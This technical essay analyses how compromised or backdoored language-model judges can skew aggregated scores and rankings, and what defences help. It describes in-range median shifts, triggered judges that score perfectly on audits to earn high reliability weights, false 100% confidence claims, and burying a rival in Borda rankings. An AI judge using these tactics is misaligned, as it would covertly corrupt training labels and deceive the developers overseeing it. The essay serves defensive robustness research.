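An attacker can submit moderate scores without reducing their effect on the median. Two 6s shift the median as far as two 10s, and they match a score that an honest judge gave. The mean shifts less as the corrupted scores become more moderate, so when they are 7s or 6s, it stays closer to its honest value than the median does.

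Filtering out unusual scores does not stop corrupted scores that fall within the normal range. Suppose the aggregator discards every score more than two points from the median and takes the median of the rest. It would discard corrupted scores of 10 and return 5, the honest result, but it would keep corrupted scores of 7 and return 6. *A Parametric Framework for the Comparison of Methods of Very Robust Regression* (2014) describes the same pattern in a simulation of line fitting. A cluster of outliers caused negligible bias when very close to the line or far from it, and appreciable bias only at intermediate distances.

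### How far the median can move

The five honest scores, from lowest to highest, are h1 to h5. Their median is h3, but the panel's median is the fourth-lowest of all seven scores. It is h4 if both corrupted scores are at or above h4, and h2 if both are at or below h2. Any other placement gives a median between these two, so the attacker can only move the median within the range from h2 to h4. In our example, h2 and h3 are both 5 and h4 is 6, so the attacker can raise the median by one point but cannot lower it.

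For an odd panel of n judges with f compromised, the median stays between the honest scores ranked (n + 1)/2 − f and (n + 1)/2. With one compromised judge out of seven, it stays between the third and fourth of the six honest scores. With three, it can fall anywhere from the lowest to the highest of the four honest scores.

In statistics, the maximum bias is the largest shift that a given share of corrupted data can cause in an estimate. *When does the Tukey median work?* (2020) defines the breakdown point as the smallest share at which the maximum bias becomes infinite. Below that share, the maximum bias is finite but not zero.

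We can calculate it for a large panel whose honest scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose a fraction ε of the judges is compromised and they all score above the panel's median, which ends up a distance x above the honest centre. Half of all the scores lie below the median, and all of those are honest, so

(1 − ε) × Φ(x/σ) = 1/2

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. Solving for x gives

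x = σ × Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − ε)))

| Compromised share (ε) | Shift in the median | Distance at which corrupted scores would move the mean as far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.32σ | 1.59σ |
| 0.3 | 0.57σ | 1.89σ |
| 0.4 | 0.97σ | 2.42σ |

The attacker only has to place its scores slightly beyond the shift in the second column to achieve that shift. With 30% of the panel compromised, scores 0.6σ above the honest centre are enough, and more than a quarter of honest scores are higher than that. The last column shows how much further out the scores would have to be to shift the mean by the same amount.

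The formula is a good approximation even for small panels. For two compromised judges out of seven, it gives an average shift of 0.52σ, and the exact value is 0.50σ.

Adding judges does not help if the compromised share stays the same. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) gives the median's squared error, for ε below one fifth, as at most a constant times

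σ² × (1/n + ε²)

and only the first term shrinks as n grows. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) reports simulations in which the median's bias was 0.315 with 25 observations and 0.318 in the largest samples. Making the outliers more extreme did not change it.

A more sophisticated rule would not remove the shift either. *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (2025) credits Huber's 1964 paper with showing that the median has the smallest maximum bias of any equivariant rule, meaning one whose result rises by a point when every score does. Acharya and colleagues prove a limit on all rules with an argument that also explains this result. Suppose σ is one point and 30% of a large panel is compromised. The attacker can then give the same distribution of scores to an answer that deserves 5 and one that deserves 6.13, by adding suitable high scores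 to the first and suitable low scores to the second. Any rule must return the same number for both, so it is wrong on at least one of them by at least 0.57 points, which is the median's maximum bias.

### How a small shift reverses a preference

Call the answer in our example A, and suppose the honest judges give a rival answer, B, scores of 5, 5, 6, 6 and 6. B's honest median is 6 and A's is 5, so the panel should prefer B. The two compromised judges each give A 6 and B 5. The scores are now

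A: 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7

B: 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6

and the medians are 6 for A and 5 for B. The attacker has reversed the preference using only scores that honest judges also gave to the same answers. The mean reverses too, because the honest means were only 0.2 points apart, but the result is much closer, at 5.57 to 5.43.

The attacker gains twice in a comparison because it can raise one median and lower the other. Suppose B is better than A by one standard deviation (σ) of the honest scores, and honest errors are independent and follow a bell curve. A panel of seven honest judges would prefer A about 6% of the time. If two of the seven were compromised, the panel would prefer A about half the time. If the panel compared means instead, each compromised judge would have to score A about 2.5σ above B to have the same effect.

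A pass mark is vulnerable in the same way. On the medical panel run by Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, honest scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 for one kind of harm have a median of 0.4, which meets the critical threshold. If two compromised judges each add a score of 0.3, the median falls to 0.3 and the answer passes, unless another kind of harm triggers the critical label.

### Where researchers demonstrated the attack

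The best-known demonstrations come from distributed training, where a server combines updates from many computers, called workers, over many rounds. Earlier defences against malicious workers assumed that a harmful update would differ greatly from the others.

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that corrupted values can shift a result while staying inside the normal range. The corrupted workers used their own data to estimate the mean and spread of the honest updates, then all reported the same value slightly off the mean. The paper calculated that 24 corrupted workers out of 50 could shift each parameter by about 1.75 standard deviations without standing out. The formula for the median gives 1.77 standard deviations for the same share of corrupted workers.

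Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on a small image classifier, with 20% of the workers shifting every parameter by 1σ. Accuracy fell by 28% when the server averaged the updates and by 45% when it used a form of trimmed mean. It fell by 66% under Krum, a rule that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, and by 52% under Bulyan, which combines Krum with trimming. Averaging did best because the honest majority diluted the shift to 0.2σ, but they did not recommend averaging because simpler attacks can defeat it.

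Smaller changes could plant a backdoor. In a test on handwritten digits, with 24% of the workers corrupted, the trimmed mean produced a model that misread every image with a particular pattern in one corner. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 95.3%, compared with 96.1% without an attack.

A NeurIPS reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* (2019), playing devil's advocate, asked whether it was a tautology that defences fail when their assumptions don't hold. The objection is partly fair for defences that assume harmful updates lie far from the honest ones, but it does not apply to the median's breakdown point, which makes no such assumption. An in-range attack does not violate the breakdown guarantee, but it can still do damage by shifting the median within the limits the guarantee allows.

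Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) pointed out in *Fall of Empires* that earlier proofs had limited the distance between the combined update and the true one, but training also requires the update to point in the right direction. In their example, three honest workers report −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two corrupted workers report −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, close to the honest mean but with the opposite sign. The corrupted workers could have produced the same median by each reporting −0.1, which is within the honest range. In an experiment with 25 workers, training with the median failed when 12 of them sent reversed updates and stopped making progress when those 12 sent zeros.

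The main reply, *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021), proved that a rule that ignores workers' behavior in earlier rounds can leave an error that never disappears, however long training lasts. In a single round, ordinary noise hides the attacker's small shift. Over many rounds, the noise averages out, leaving any shift that always points the same way.

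Their remedy is for each worker to send a running average of its updates, known as momentum:

new average = (1 − β) × new update + β × old average

With β at 0.9, each worker's momentum average covers roughly its last ten updates. Averaging brings honest workers' values closer together, which makes it harder for the attacker to submit harmful values that look normal. In tests with five attackers among 25 workers, momentum generally improved every robust rule. It worked best with clipping, which limits how far any one worker can pull the result from the previous round's. The proof requires the same workers to be corrupt throughout. If the attacker can corrupt different workers in each round, no rule can eliminate the error.

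Malinovskii (2026) proves in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* that clipping the differences between successive updates can protect training even when only some workers take part in each round.

### What carries over to judging

The limits on a single round apply equally to judges, because they depend only on the numbers the aggregator receives. If each number is B's score minus A's, the reversed sign in Xie and colleagues' example corresponds to the reversed preference in ours. They proved that the median is vulnerable when the true update is small compared with the spread of honest updates, which happens as training nears its end. The equivalent for a judge panel is a close comparison, which can occur at any time.

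The accumulation of error carries over less directly to judge panels. In distributed training, each round starts from the model the previous round produced, so small shifts add up. A panel usually judges each item once, and a shift on one item does not change the scores on the next. Acharya and colleagues make this distinction and conclude that the error on each item is what matters for a panel. Some other attacks also depend on repeated updates. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) showed that small errors can trap training at a point that only looks like a solution, which has no equivalent in a single judgment.

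Krum's poor results are also partly specific to training. The image classifier had about a million parameters, whereas judges usually score a handful of attributes. With that many parameters, even an honest update was far from the mean on some of them, and a corrupted update that was slightly wrong on all of them could look more central.

However, labels biased in the same direction can have a cumulative effect even if the scores do not, because the trained model learns from all the labels. This setting resembles distributed training even more closely when a developer uses the panel's scores as rewards during reinforcement learning. The model then adapts to the scores over many rounds, and a small persistent bias can keep pushing it in the same direction.

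### Requiring a margin

The simplest defence is to accept a preference only when one answer wins by a clear margin, which the aggregator can work out from the scores. If at most two of seven scores are corrupted, the median of the honest scores lies between the third- and fifth-lowest of the seven, because removing up to two scores cannot move the median outside that range. The aggregator can therefore accept B over A only if B's third-lowest score is higher than A's fifth-lowest. Two compromised judges then cannot make it accept a preference that contradicts the honest medians.

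In our example, this range runs from 5 to 6 for both answers, so the aggregator doesn't rank either answer above the other. The developer can discard the pair or send it to a stronger check.

The test leaves some comparisons unlabeled. If all seven judges are honest and their errors follow a bell curve, B has to be better by about 0.7σ to pass half the time. If two are compromised and push against B, it has to be better by about 2.3σ. The attacker can still keep many close comparisons from being labeled, though it can no longer reverse them.

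A simpler improvement is for the aggregator to subtract each judge's score for A from its score for B, then take the median of the seven differences. This leaves the attacker one median to move instead of two. In a large panel with two sevenths of the judges compromised, it reduces the largest gap the attacker can typically reverse from 1.05σ to 0.74σ. The limit is lower still if judges who are strict with one answer tend to be strict with the other, because subtraction cancels the shared strictness. With a correlation of 0.5 between a judge's two scores, the limit is 0.52σ.

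### Tighter rubrics

Every limit on the attacker's shift is proportional to σ, so anything that brings honest scores closer together also restricts the attacker. If the honest judges had scored A at 5, 5, 5, 5 and 6, the second- and fourth-lowest honest scores would both be 5, and two compromised judges could not move the median.

One way to reduce the spread is to ask judges specific questions instead of asking for a general impression. In *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark for legal consultation, judges decide whether a response meets concrete requirements, such as making a particular inquiry or establishing a particular fact. The score is the share of requirements met. A compromised judge can still lower a score slightly, but only by answering a specific question falsely, and an auditor can check that answer.

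*DLawBench* takes the median of three judges' scores and explains that if one judge is unusually strict or lenient, the other two determine the result. This is true of an honest outlier, but a compromised judge can choose which of the two honest scores becomes the result. Specific questions help because they tend to bring those two scores closer together.

The rubric should also match the aggregator's thresholds. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa tell their judges that scores from 0.2 to 0.5 mean "acceptable", yet a median of 0.4 makes an answer critical. A compromised judge can therefore move an answer across the threshold while keeping its own score in the "acceptable" range. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa list this mismatch as a limitation and recommend aligning the boundaries.

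A tighter rubric cannot remove all disagreement about qualities such as style. It can also make honest judges agree on the wrong score if its questions leave out something important.

### Looking for a judge that leans one way

A developer can adapt Karimireddy and colleagues' use of history by tracking how far each judge's scores deviate from the panel's. Averaging a judge's deviations might work, but averaging its raw scores would not, because the items differ in quality. The method requires that the same members stay corrupt, which is a reasonable condition for judges because the developer knows which model gave each score.

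Honest judges also tend to score high or low, so a simple test for one-sided deviation would flag Gemma3-27B, the strictest judge on the medical panel for all three sets of questions. The developer can instead measure each judge's usual bias on items with known answers and subtract it. Acharya and colleagues describe this calibration as a complement to robust rules, but it works only if the bias is stable. A judge with a trigger can behave normally on every calibration item.

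Coarse scoring makes small deviations harder to recognise. Another judge on the medical panel, OLMo-32B, used only seven different values, and three of them made up 98.5% of its scores. An attacker who moves from one common value to the next looks ordinary when honest judges often do the same.

A rare trigger makes the test even weaker. Suppose a compromised judge adds one point on 2% of items, and its deviations otherwise vary with a standard deviation of one point. Its average deviation rises by only 0.02 points, which would reach three standard errors after about 22,500 items. If the auditor knew which items had the trigger, nine of them would be enough. Otherwise, the auditor has to test many possible features, and testing 10,000 at three standard errors would produce about 27 false alarms for each honest judge.

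Measuring judges against the panel's own median can make compromised judges appear among the most accurate. When the two compromised judges gave A a score of 6, the panel's median was also 6, so their deviation was zero, while the two honest judges that gave 5, the correct median, were each a point away. The test therefore needs reference scores from outside the panel, such as those of trusted human reviewers, on the kinds of items that the attacker is likely to target.

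## Weighting judges by past reliability

A developer can use a record of past verdicts to estimate how accurate each judge is and give more accurate judges more voting power. The voting power a judge gets from this estimate is its reliability weight. Weighting makes a panel more accurate when its judges are honest but differ in quality. However, a compromised judge can also earn a large weight and then outvote several honest judges.

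### The best weights for honest judges

Suppose the judges err independently and "yes" and "no" are equally common. If the true label is "yes", a judge with accuracy p votes "yes" with probability p and "no" with probability 1 − p. If the true label is "no", the two probabilities swap. To compare the labels, the aggregator can divide the probability of the observed votes under "yes" by their probability under "no". Each "yes" vote multiplies this ratio by p/(1 − p), and each "no" vote divides it by the same amount. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each judge's vote counts for

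w = log(p / (1 − p))

and the panel should choose the label whose supporters have the larger total weight. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush with proving in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors under these assumptions.

| Judge's accuracy | Weight (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
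| 95% | 2.94 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

If all judges are equally accurate, their weights are equal and the rule is majority vote. A judge that is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so the aggregator reverses its vote. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) points out this reversal and warns that optimal weights can cause problems in practice.

Weighting can improve accuracy substantially when one judge is much better than the rest. With one judge at 95% and four at 70%, a plain majority is right 90.3% of the time, which is worse than the best judge alone. The weighted panel is right 95.4% of the time. Weighting also removes the penalty for adding weak judges. Adding two judges with 60% accuracy lowered our seven-judge panel from 96.7% to 95.9% when all votes counted equally. With weighting, their combined weight is only 0.81, less than that of one original judge,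 so they can't overturn a 4–3 vote and the panel stays at 96.7%.

The developer has to estimate p from a limited number of test items, and a perfect record gives an infinite weight. A judge that is right 95% of the time has a 7.7% chance of a perfect record on 50 items, and its vote would then override everyone else's. For short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. They note that this rule cannot exploit a single highly competent expert. This limitation is an advantage when an attacker poses as such an expert.

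### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Often there are no known answers to test the judges on. Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates the judges' reliability and the true labels together, from the votes alone. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply it to preference labels. For yes/no votes it works as follows:

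1. For each item, take the share of "yes" votes as a first estimate of the probability that the true label is "yes".
2. Using these probabilities as provisional answers, estimate how often each judge votes "yes" when the truth is "yes" and how often it votes "no" when the truth is "no". Also estimate how common each label is.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label for each item. It is proportional to how common the label is, multiplied by each judge's probability of voting as it did if that label were true.
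4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose judges A and B both vote yes, no, yes, no on four items, while C votes no, no, yes, yes. The vote shares give first estimates of 67%, 0%, 100% and 33% for the probability of "yes". Against these estimates, A and B are each 83% accurate (odds of 5 to 1) and C is 67% accurate (2 to 1). On the first item, the odds of "yes" become 5 × 5 / 2, or 12.5 to 1, which raises the probability of "yes" from 67% to 93%. After a few more rounds, the estimated accuracy of A and B reaches 100% and C's falls to 50%, so C's votes get zero weight.

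Four items are far too few for a real estimate, but the example shows that the method treats agreement as evidence of reliability. A and B got perfect scores because they agreed with each other, and they would get the same scores if an attacker controlled both and made them vote alike. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies the method to language-model judges and states its assumption that judges' votes are independent of each other once an item's true label is known. Judges that share errors violate this assumption even without an attacker.

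The method also needs a lot of data, because it estimates a full table of error rates for every judge. On a five-point scale, that table has 25 cells. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, proposes a model with only five numbers per judge: one for how closely its scores follow an item's quality, and four for where it draws the lines between scores. Ahn tested both methods on a panel of five language models and measured how well the combined scores correlated with human ratings:

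| Rule | 1,600 news summaries | 50 news summaries | 19,725 translations | 50 translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.521 | 0.526 | 0.416 | 0.402 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.538 | 0.545 | 0.418 | 0.400 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.555 | 0.529 | 0.423 | 0.399 |
| AGORA | 0.556 | 0.550 | 0.426 | 0.409 |

With 50 items, Dawid–Skene lost most or all of its advantage over the mean. On the summaries, it also did worse than the trimmed mean, which estimates nothing about the judges.

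Better labels can improve the model trained on them. Huang and colleagues used 10,461 comparisons from 227 human annotators to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user queries, was 43.7% with ordinary vote counting and 45.4% with Dawid–Skene labels. It reached 46.6% when they also reduced the influence of comparisons on which reliable annotators disagreed. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimated annotators' reliability during training and gained up to 7.0 percentage points on another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. Neither experiment included an attacker who behaved well to get a higher weight.

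### How a triggered judge earns a high weight

All of these methods assign each judge one reliability for all items, but a judge with a trigger has one reliability on ordinary items and another on the items the attacker cares about.

Suppose a panel has four honest judges, each independently right 80% of the time, and one compromised judge. The compromised judge is wrong on the 1% of items that contain a trigger and right on all others, so even a perfect audit would measure its accuracy at 99%. Its log-odds weight is therefore 4.6, more than the combined 4.2 of three honest judges. On items with the trigger, the right label wins only if all four honest judges choose it, which happens 41% of the time. Under a plain majority, three of the four are enough, and the panel is right on 82% of these items.

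A developer comparing the two rules on a random sample of items would probably choose the weighted panel, which is the wrong choice. Over all items, the weighted panel is right 99.3% of the time and the plain majority 97.1%, because the compromised judge is better on ordinary items.

In this panel, weighting starts to help the attacker once its judge's accuracy passes 94.1%, because the judge then has more than twice the weight of an honest one. The best judge that Norman and colleagues tested scored 96% on the difficult JudgeBench set, so such accuracy is within reach on some tasks. An attacker could also train its judge on the developer's test items if they are public. A backdoor need not lower a judge's accuracy on ordinary inputs, since the poisoned safety filter built by Tong and colleagues lost none on ordinary prompts.

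The specification for our panel of seven assumed that the two compromised judges are right 80% of the time on ordinary items. Weighting gives an attacker a reason to make them more accurate on these items. If they are right on all ordinary items and the trigger occurs in 2% of items, each has a measured accuracy of 98% and gets a weight of 3.89. Their combined weight of 7.78 exceeds the five honest judges' 6.93, so the weighted panel is wrong on every item with the trigger, whereas a plain majority is right on 73.7% of them.

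The same problem affects methods that weight individual labels during training. Cao and colleagues calculate how likely each label is to be correct by combining the annotator's estimated reliability with the current model's prediction. Suppose the model assigns a label only a 10% chance of being correct. The formula raises that chance to 31% if the annotator's reliability is 80%, and to 84% if it is 98%. An annotator's good record can therefore make training accept a label that the model rated as probably wrong.

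### Tolerance as a share of the total weight

With weights, the number of compromised judges no longer determines whether the panel withstands them. Berend and Kontorovich express an error in terms of weight: the panel fails when the judges that are right hold at most half of the total. If compromised judges hold a share φ of the weight and every honest judge is right, the panel withstands them as long as φ is below one half. If honest judges are right with probability p, the limit for a large panel is

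φ < 1 − 1/(2p)

which is the earlier formula with a share of weight in place of a share of judges. When honest judges differ in accuracy, p is their average accuracy, with each judge counted in proportion to its weight.

| Panel | Compromised share of judges | Compromised share of weight | Limit for a large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| One compromised judge at 99%, four honest at 80% | 20% | 45% | 37.5% |
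| Two compromised judges at 98%, five honest at 80% | 29% | 53% | 37.5% |

Both panels are within the limit if we count judges and beyond it if we count weight.

The number of compromised judges is easy to confuse with their share of the voting weight. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models*, describe a network of models that vote on whether one model's answer is the best available. Each model's weight depends on scores for answer quality and trustworthiness, and acceptance requires more than two thirds of the total weight. Their proof assumes at most f malicious models out of 3f + 1 and treats those f models as holding only f/n of the weight, where n is the number of models, but weights that depend on past performance do not guarantee that share.

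Their weights are proportional to the scores, so they vary less than log-odds weights. But if our panel of seven used log-odds weights with a two-thirds quorum, the right label could never reach the quorum on items with the trigger, and the wrong label would reach it on 26% of them. In the design by Luo and colleagues, the model that leads a round also sets the other models' weights, which gives a compromised leader another way to influence the result.

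### Poisoned reliability estimates in crowdsourcing

A compromised judge can also gain weight by distorting the estimates themselves. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, studied this with human workers who give numerical ratings. One of the systems they attacked, called CRH, alternates between two steps. It calculates a weighted average for each item, then gives each worker the weight

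log(total distance of all workers' ratings from the averages / this worker's distance)

so workers close to the averages gain influence over the next averages. The system has no answer key, and a worker who pulls an average towards its own rating also improves its own score.

Their attacker searched for the most damaging ratings within the range of honest ones. It rated an item normally when it had little chance of changing the result, which kept its weight high for the other items. This is the same strategy as a trigger, except that the attacker calculated which items to attack.

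In one dataset, Emotion, 38 workers rated 700 texts from −100 to 100, with ten ratings per text. When attackers made up 10% of the workers, the average squared error on the targeted texts was 93.69, which means a typical shift of about 9.7 points. By the paper's formula, each targeted text had one malicious rating alongside ten honest ones. With equal weights, the malicious rating would typically have had to be about 106 points from the honest average to cause such a shift. In a test with 20% attackers, the malicious workers ended up with higher weights than the honest ones.

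These attackers knew the aggregation method and every honest rating, which is more than our specification allows. The attack also worked when they saw only some of the honest ratings, though it did less damage.

Fang and colleagues tested two defences. The first sorts an item's ratings from lowest to highest, divides them into groups, takes the weighted average within each group, and returns the median of those averages. Because the ratings are sorted, the result comes from the middle of the range, much as in a heavily trimmed mean, and a large weight matters only among central ratings. On a dataset of temperature forecasts with 30% attackers, this defence still left a squared error of 14.57, or about 3.8 degrees. The second defence removes the workers whose absence would change the results most. It worked better than the first, but the operator has to know that an attack is under way and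 how many workers are malicious.

### Credibility scores and reported confidence

Several recent systems weight language models by their track record or by how confident they are. Ebrahimi and colleagues gave each agent a credibility score that started at 0.5 and changed after every question:

new score = old score × (1 + learning rate × contribution × reward)

The reward, from −1 to 1, reflected the quality of the team's answer, and the contribution measured the agent's part in producing it. In most experiments, a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, judged both.

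With three hostile agents among five, this raised the accuracy of a team based on Qwen2.5-7B to 75.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 65% when the coordinator did not see the scores. Plain majority vote still did better on those problems, which Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute to mistakes in judging contributions to mathematical reasoning. When a small model replaced GPT-4o mini as the evaluator, the team's accuracy fell by 54%. The researchers acknowledge that if a stronger evaluator is available, giving it the task directly may be better.

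The hostile agents in these tests had instructions to introduce errors throughout, so they were soon identifiable from their records. The results support giving less weight to a judge that is consistently bad, but they provide little evidence about one that misbehaves on 2% of items. The researchers warn that more sophisticated adversaries might evade the scores.

Confidence-weighted voting ignores past reliability and weights each model's answer by how sure the model is of it. *Persuasion from Within* (2026) describes one such method, CP-WBFT, which has two stages. First, less confident agents replace their answers with those of more confident neighbours. An aggregator then returns the answer with the highest average confidence, regardless of how many agents support it. One agent that claims 100% confidence therefore beats six that agree on another answer with 90% confidence.

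We saw earlier that one hostile agent in seven ruined this method on commonsense questions by claiming complete confidence. Lee and colleagues found that stronger models do not fix the problem. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, average accuracy fell from about 61% to zero in two of the three network layouts they tested. They also combined four agents based on GPT-5.6-sol, which had solved every problem in another competition set, with three hostile agents. After the agents exchanged answers and confidence values, the four strong agents were right on 10% of the problems. When each agent instead scored the others' answers itself and ignored their claimed confidence, the four were right on 93%.

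*Persuasion from Within* uses a different remedy. The software running the experiment calculates each agent's confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its answer, and agents cannot report it themselves. This prevents false claims as long as the developer can obtain those probabilities from a source the attacker doesn't control. However, confidence defaults to 1.0 when the software finds no suitable token, a flaw that a panel's designer should avoid.

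Token probabilities also measure a judge's certainty, not its accuracy. Training a judge to give a wrong label whenever it sees a trigger raises the probability it assigns to that label, so a backdoored judge is likely to be confident in the wrong label when the trigger appears.

### Limiting what a high weight can do

Capping the weights is the most dependable remedy because it does not require the developer to know the trigger. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) uses a mathematical model of agents that influence one another's opinions and similarly concludes that limiting the weight other agents give an adversary makes the system much safer.

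We can calculate how tight the cap must be. Suppose a panel has an odd number of judges, f of them are compromised, and all honest judges have the same weight. When a bare majority of the panel consists of honest judges that are right, they outnumber the honest judges that are wrong by f + 1. The compromised judges cannot overturn that lead if each of them has less than

1 + 1/f

times the weight of an honest judge. With one compromised judge the limit is twice an honest weight, and with two it is one and a half times. The cautious weight of accuracy minus one half meets the first limit in our five-judge example, since 0.49 is 1.63 times 0.30, and the panel returns to 82%. It fails the second in the panel of seven, where 0.48 is 1.6 times 0.30. The panel is then right on 32.8% of items with the trigger.

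With such a cap, the weighted rule always gives the same result as a plain majority if at most f judges are at the cap and all the others have equal weights. The panel then gains nothing from giving an excellent honest judge extra weight, but it can still benefit from lowering the weights of judges with poor records. A developer can do this without raising any judge above the level of an ordinary good one. Lowering honest judges' weights increases the attacker's share, so the developer should recalculate that share afterwards.

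Other remedies estimate a judge's reliability on particular items or types of item. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) trains models to predict each judge's reliability on each item, selects the judges with the highest predicted reliability, and weights their scores accordingly. A simpler version keeps a separate record for each type of item. Suppose the 1% of items with the trigger all belong to a category that makes up 5% of the data. The compromised judge is then wrong on a fifth of that category, so its accuracy there is 80% and it gets the same weight as an honest judge. Separate records do not help if the trigger is a phrase that can occur in any category. They also divide the test data into smaller samples, which makes each estimate less precise.

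Planted test items, which have known answers and look like ordinary work, prevent judges from gaining weight merely by agreeing with one another. They would have weakened the attack on the crowdsourcing system, which relied on its own averages. But if the developer draws the items at random, they will correctly measure the triggered judge's accuracy as 99%. They can lower that judge's weight only if they contain the trigger or concentrate on the attacker's likely targets.

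| Remedy | What it prevents | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Capped weights | One judge outvoting several honest ones | Compromised judges voting with ordinary weight |
| Weights per item type | A good record elsewhere hiding failures in one category | A trigger spread across categories |
| Planted test items | Judges gaining weight by agreeing with one another | A trigger that the test items do not contain |
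| Externally computed confidence | False claims of confidence | A judge that is confidently wrong |

### When weighting still pays

Weighting is worth considering when judges differ widely in quality and the main danger is incompetence. Ahn checks the first condition without human labels by computing each judge's average score correlation with the other judges, then dividing the standard deviation of these averages by their mean. Across 60 random panels, AGORA's improvement over the plain mean tended to increase with this ratio (rank correlations of 0.73 on news summaries and 0.61 on dialogue). The check measures agreement, so a compromised judge that usually agrees with the others will look reliable.

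AGORA helped little on typical panels. Over 30 random panels of five judges with 50 items each, it raised the average correlation with human ratings by 0.008 on summaries and 0.003 on dialogue, and did not raise it on translation. A developer who expects attacks would take on a serious risk for a very small improvement.

Our seven judges are equally accurate when honest, so there is no reason to weight them by their records. But the developer does know that the two downloaded judges are the most likely to be compromised. Giving each of them slightly less than half a vote would raise accuracy on items with the trigger from 73.7% to 94.2%, above the required 90%. This has the same effect as removing both judges, because two such votes can never change the outcome among the other five. Accuracy on ordinary items would fall from 96.7% to 94.2%, just short of the required 95%. If the attacker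 has compromised one of the other five judges instead, the panel would be right on 81.9% of items with the trigger, compared with 90.1% under equal votes.

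## Strategic voting when judges rank several answers

Capping the weights stops one judge from outvoting several others, but a judge with an ordinary weight can still gain influence by choosing its ranking carefully. In a yes/no majority vote, a compromised judge doesn't need a strategy, because voting for the label the attacker wants can only help that label, whatever the other judges do. With four answers, a judge can submit 24 different rankings, and the most damaging one depends on how the others vote.

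### How one judge can overturn a majority

The Borda count is a common way to combine rankings. With four answers, each judge gives 3 points to its first choice, 2 to its second, 1 to its third and 0 to its last, and the answer with the most points wins.

Suppose three judges rank the answers A>B>C>D and one ranks them B>A>C>D. A fifth judge is compromised, and the attacker wants B to win.

| Answer | Points from the first four judges | Total if the fifth votes B>A>C>D | Total if the fifth votes B>C>D>A |
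|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 13 | 11 |
| B | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the fifth judge only moves B to first place, A still wins 13 to 12. The judge cannot give B more points, but it can take two from A by ranking A last, and B then wins 12 to 11. Voting theorists call this burying. If the panel compared A and B directly, A would win 3 to 2 under either ranking.

Burying becomes more powerful as the number of answers grows. Suppose f of n judges are compromised and all the honest judges rank A first and B second. With m answers, each honest judge gives A one point more than B, while each compromised judge can give B m − 1 points more than A. B therefore wins when f × (m − 1) exceeds n − f, which is the same as

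f/n > 1/m

With two answers, this is the familiar limit of one half. With four, it falls to a quarter, so two compromised judges out of seven can make B win 16 to 15 even though all five honest judges prefer A. With eight, one compromised judge out of seven can make B win 43 to 42.

*Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (2025), a paper on language models for personal finance, recommends Borda points for AI judges because swapping two neighbouring answers in a ranking changes each answer's total by only one point. This is a good argument when judges make honest errors, but a judge that deliberately ranks a strong answer last can lower its total by much more. The paper lists strategic voting as a weakness, but mentions only human judges.

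*LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) compares several ways to combine rankings made by language models. Two of them, average rank and Spearman aggregation, order the answers exactly as the Borda count does when every judge ranks every answer. Spearman aggregation picks the ranking that correlates best with the judges' rankings. The study also includes the Copeland method, which counts how many head-to-head majority votes each answer wins. In the five-judge example, Copeland picks A.

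### Why no ranking rule is immune

A rule is strategyproof if no participant can ever gain by misreporting its preferences. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved what is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If a voting rule doesn't involve chance, at least three answers can win, and voters may hold any ranking of them, then the rule can be strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins.

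The Copeland method is also vulnerable to strategic voting. Suppose one honest judge ranks A>B>C, another ranks C>A>B, and a compromised judge wants B to win. If the compromised judge votes B>A>C, A beats both rivals 2 to 1. If it votes B>C>A, A still beats B, but B beats C and C beats A, all by 2 to 1. The compromised judge has turned a clear win for A into a cycle, so the outcome depends on how the rule breaks cycles.

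The choice of voting rule can change which answer wins. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters whose majority preferences form a cycle. From the same rankings, the Borda count picks C, instant runoff picks A and the ranked pairs method picks B.

The theorem shows only that some voter can gain in some situation, not that such situations are common. A manipulator also needs a fair idea of how the others will vote. Our specification assumes that the attacker cannot see the other verdicts, but this is weak protection, because a compromised judge reads the same answers as the honest judges and can often guess their rankings.

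### Where the median is strategyproof

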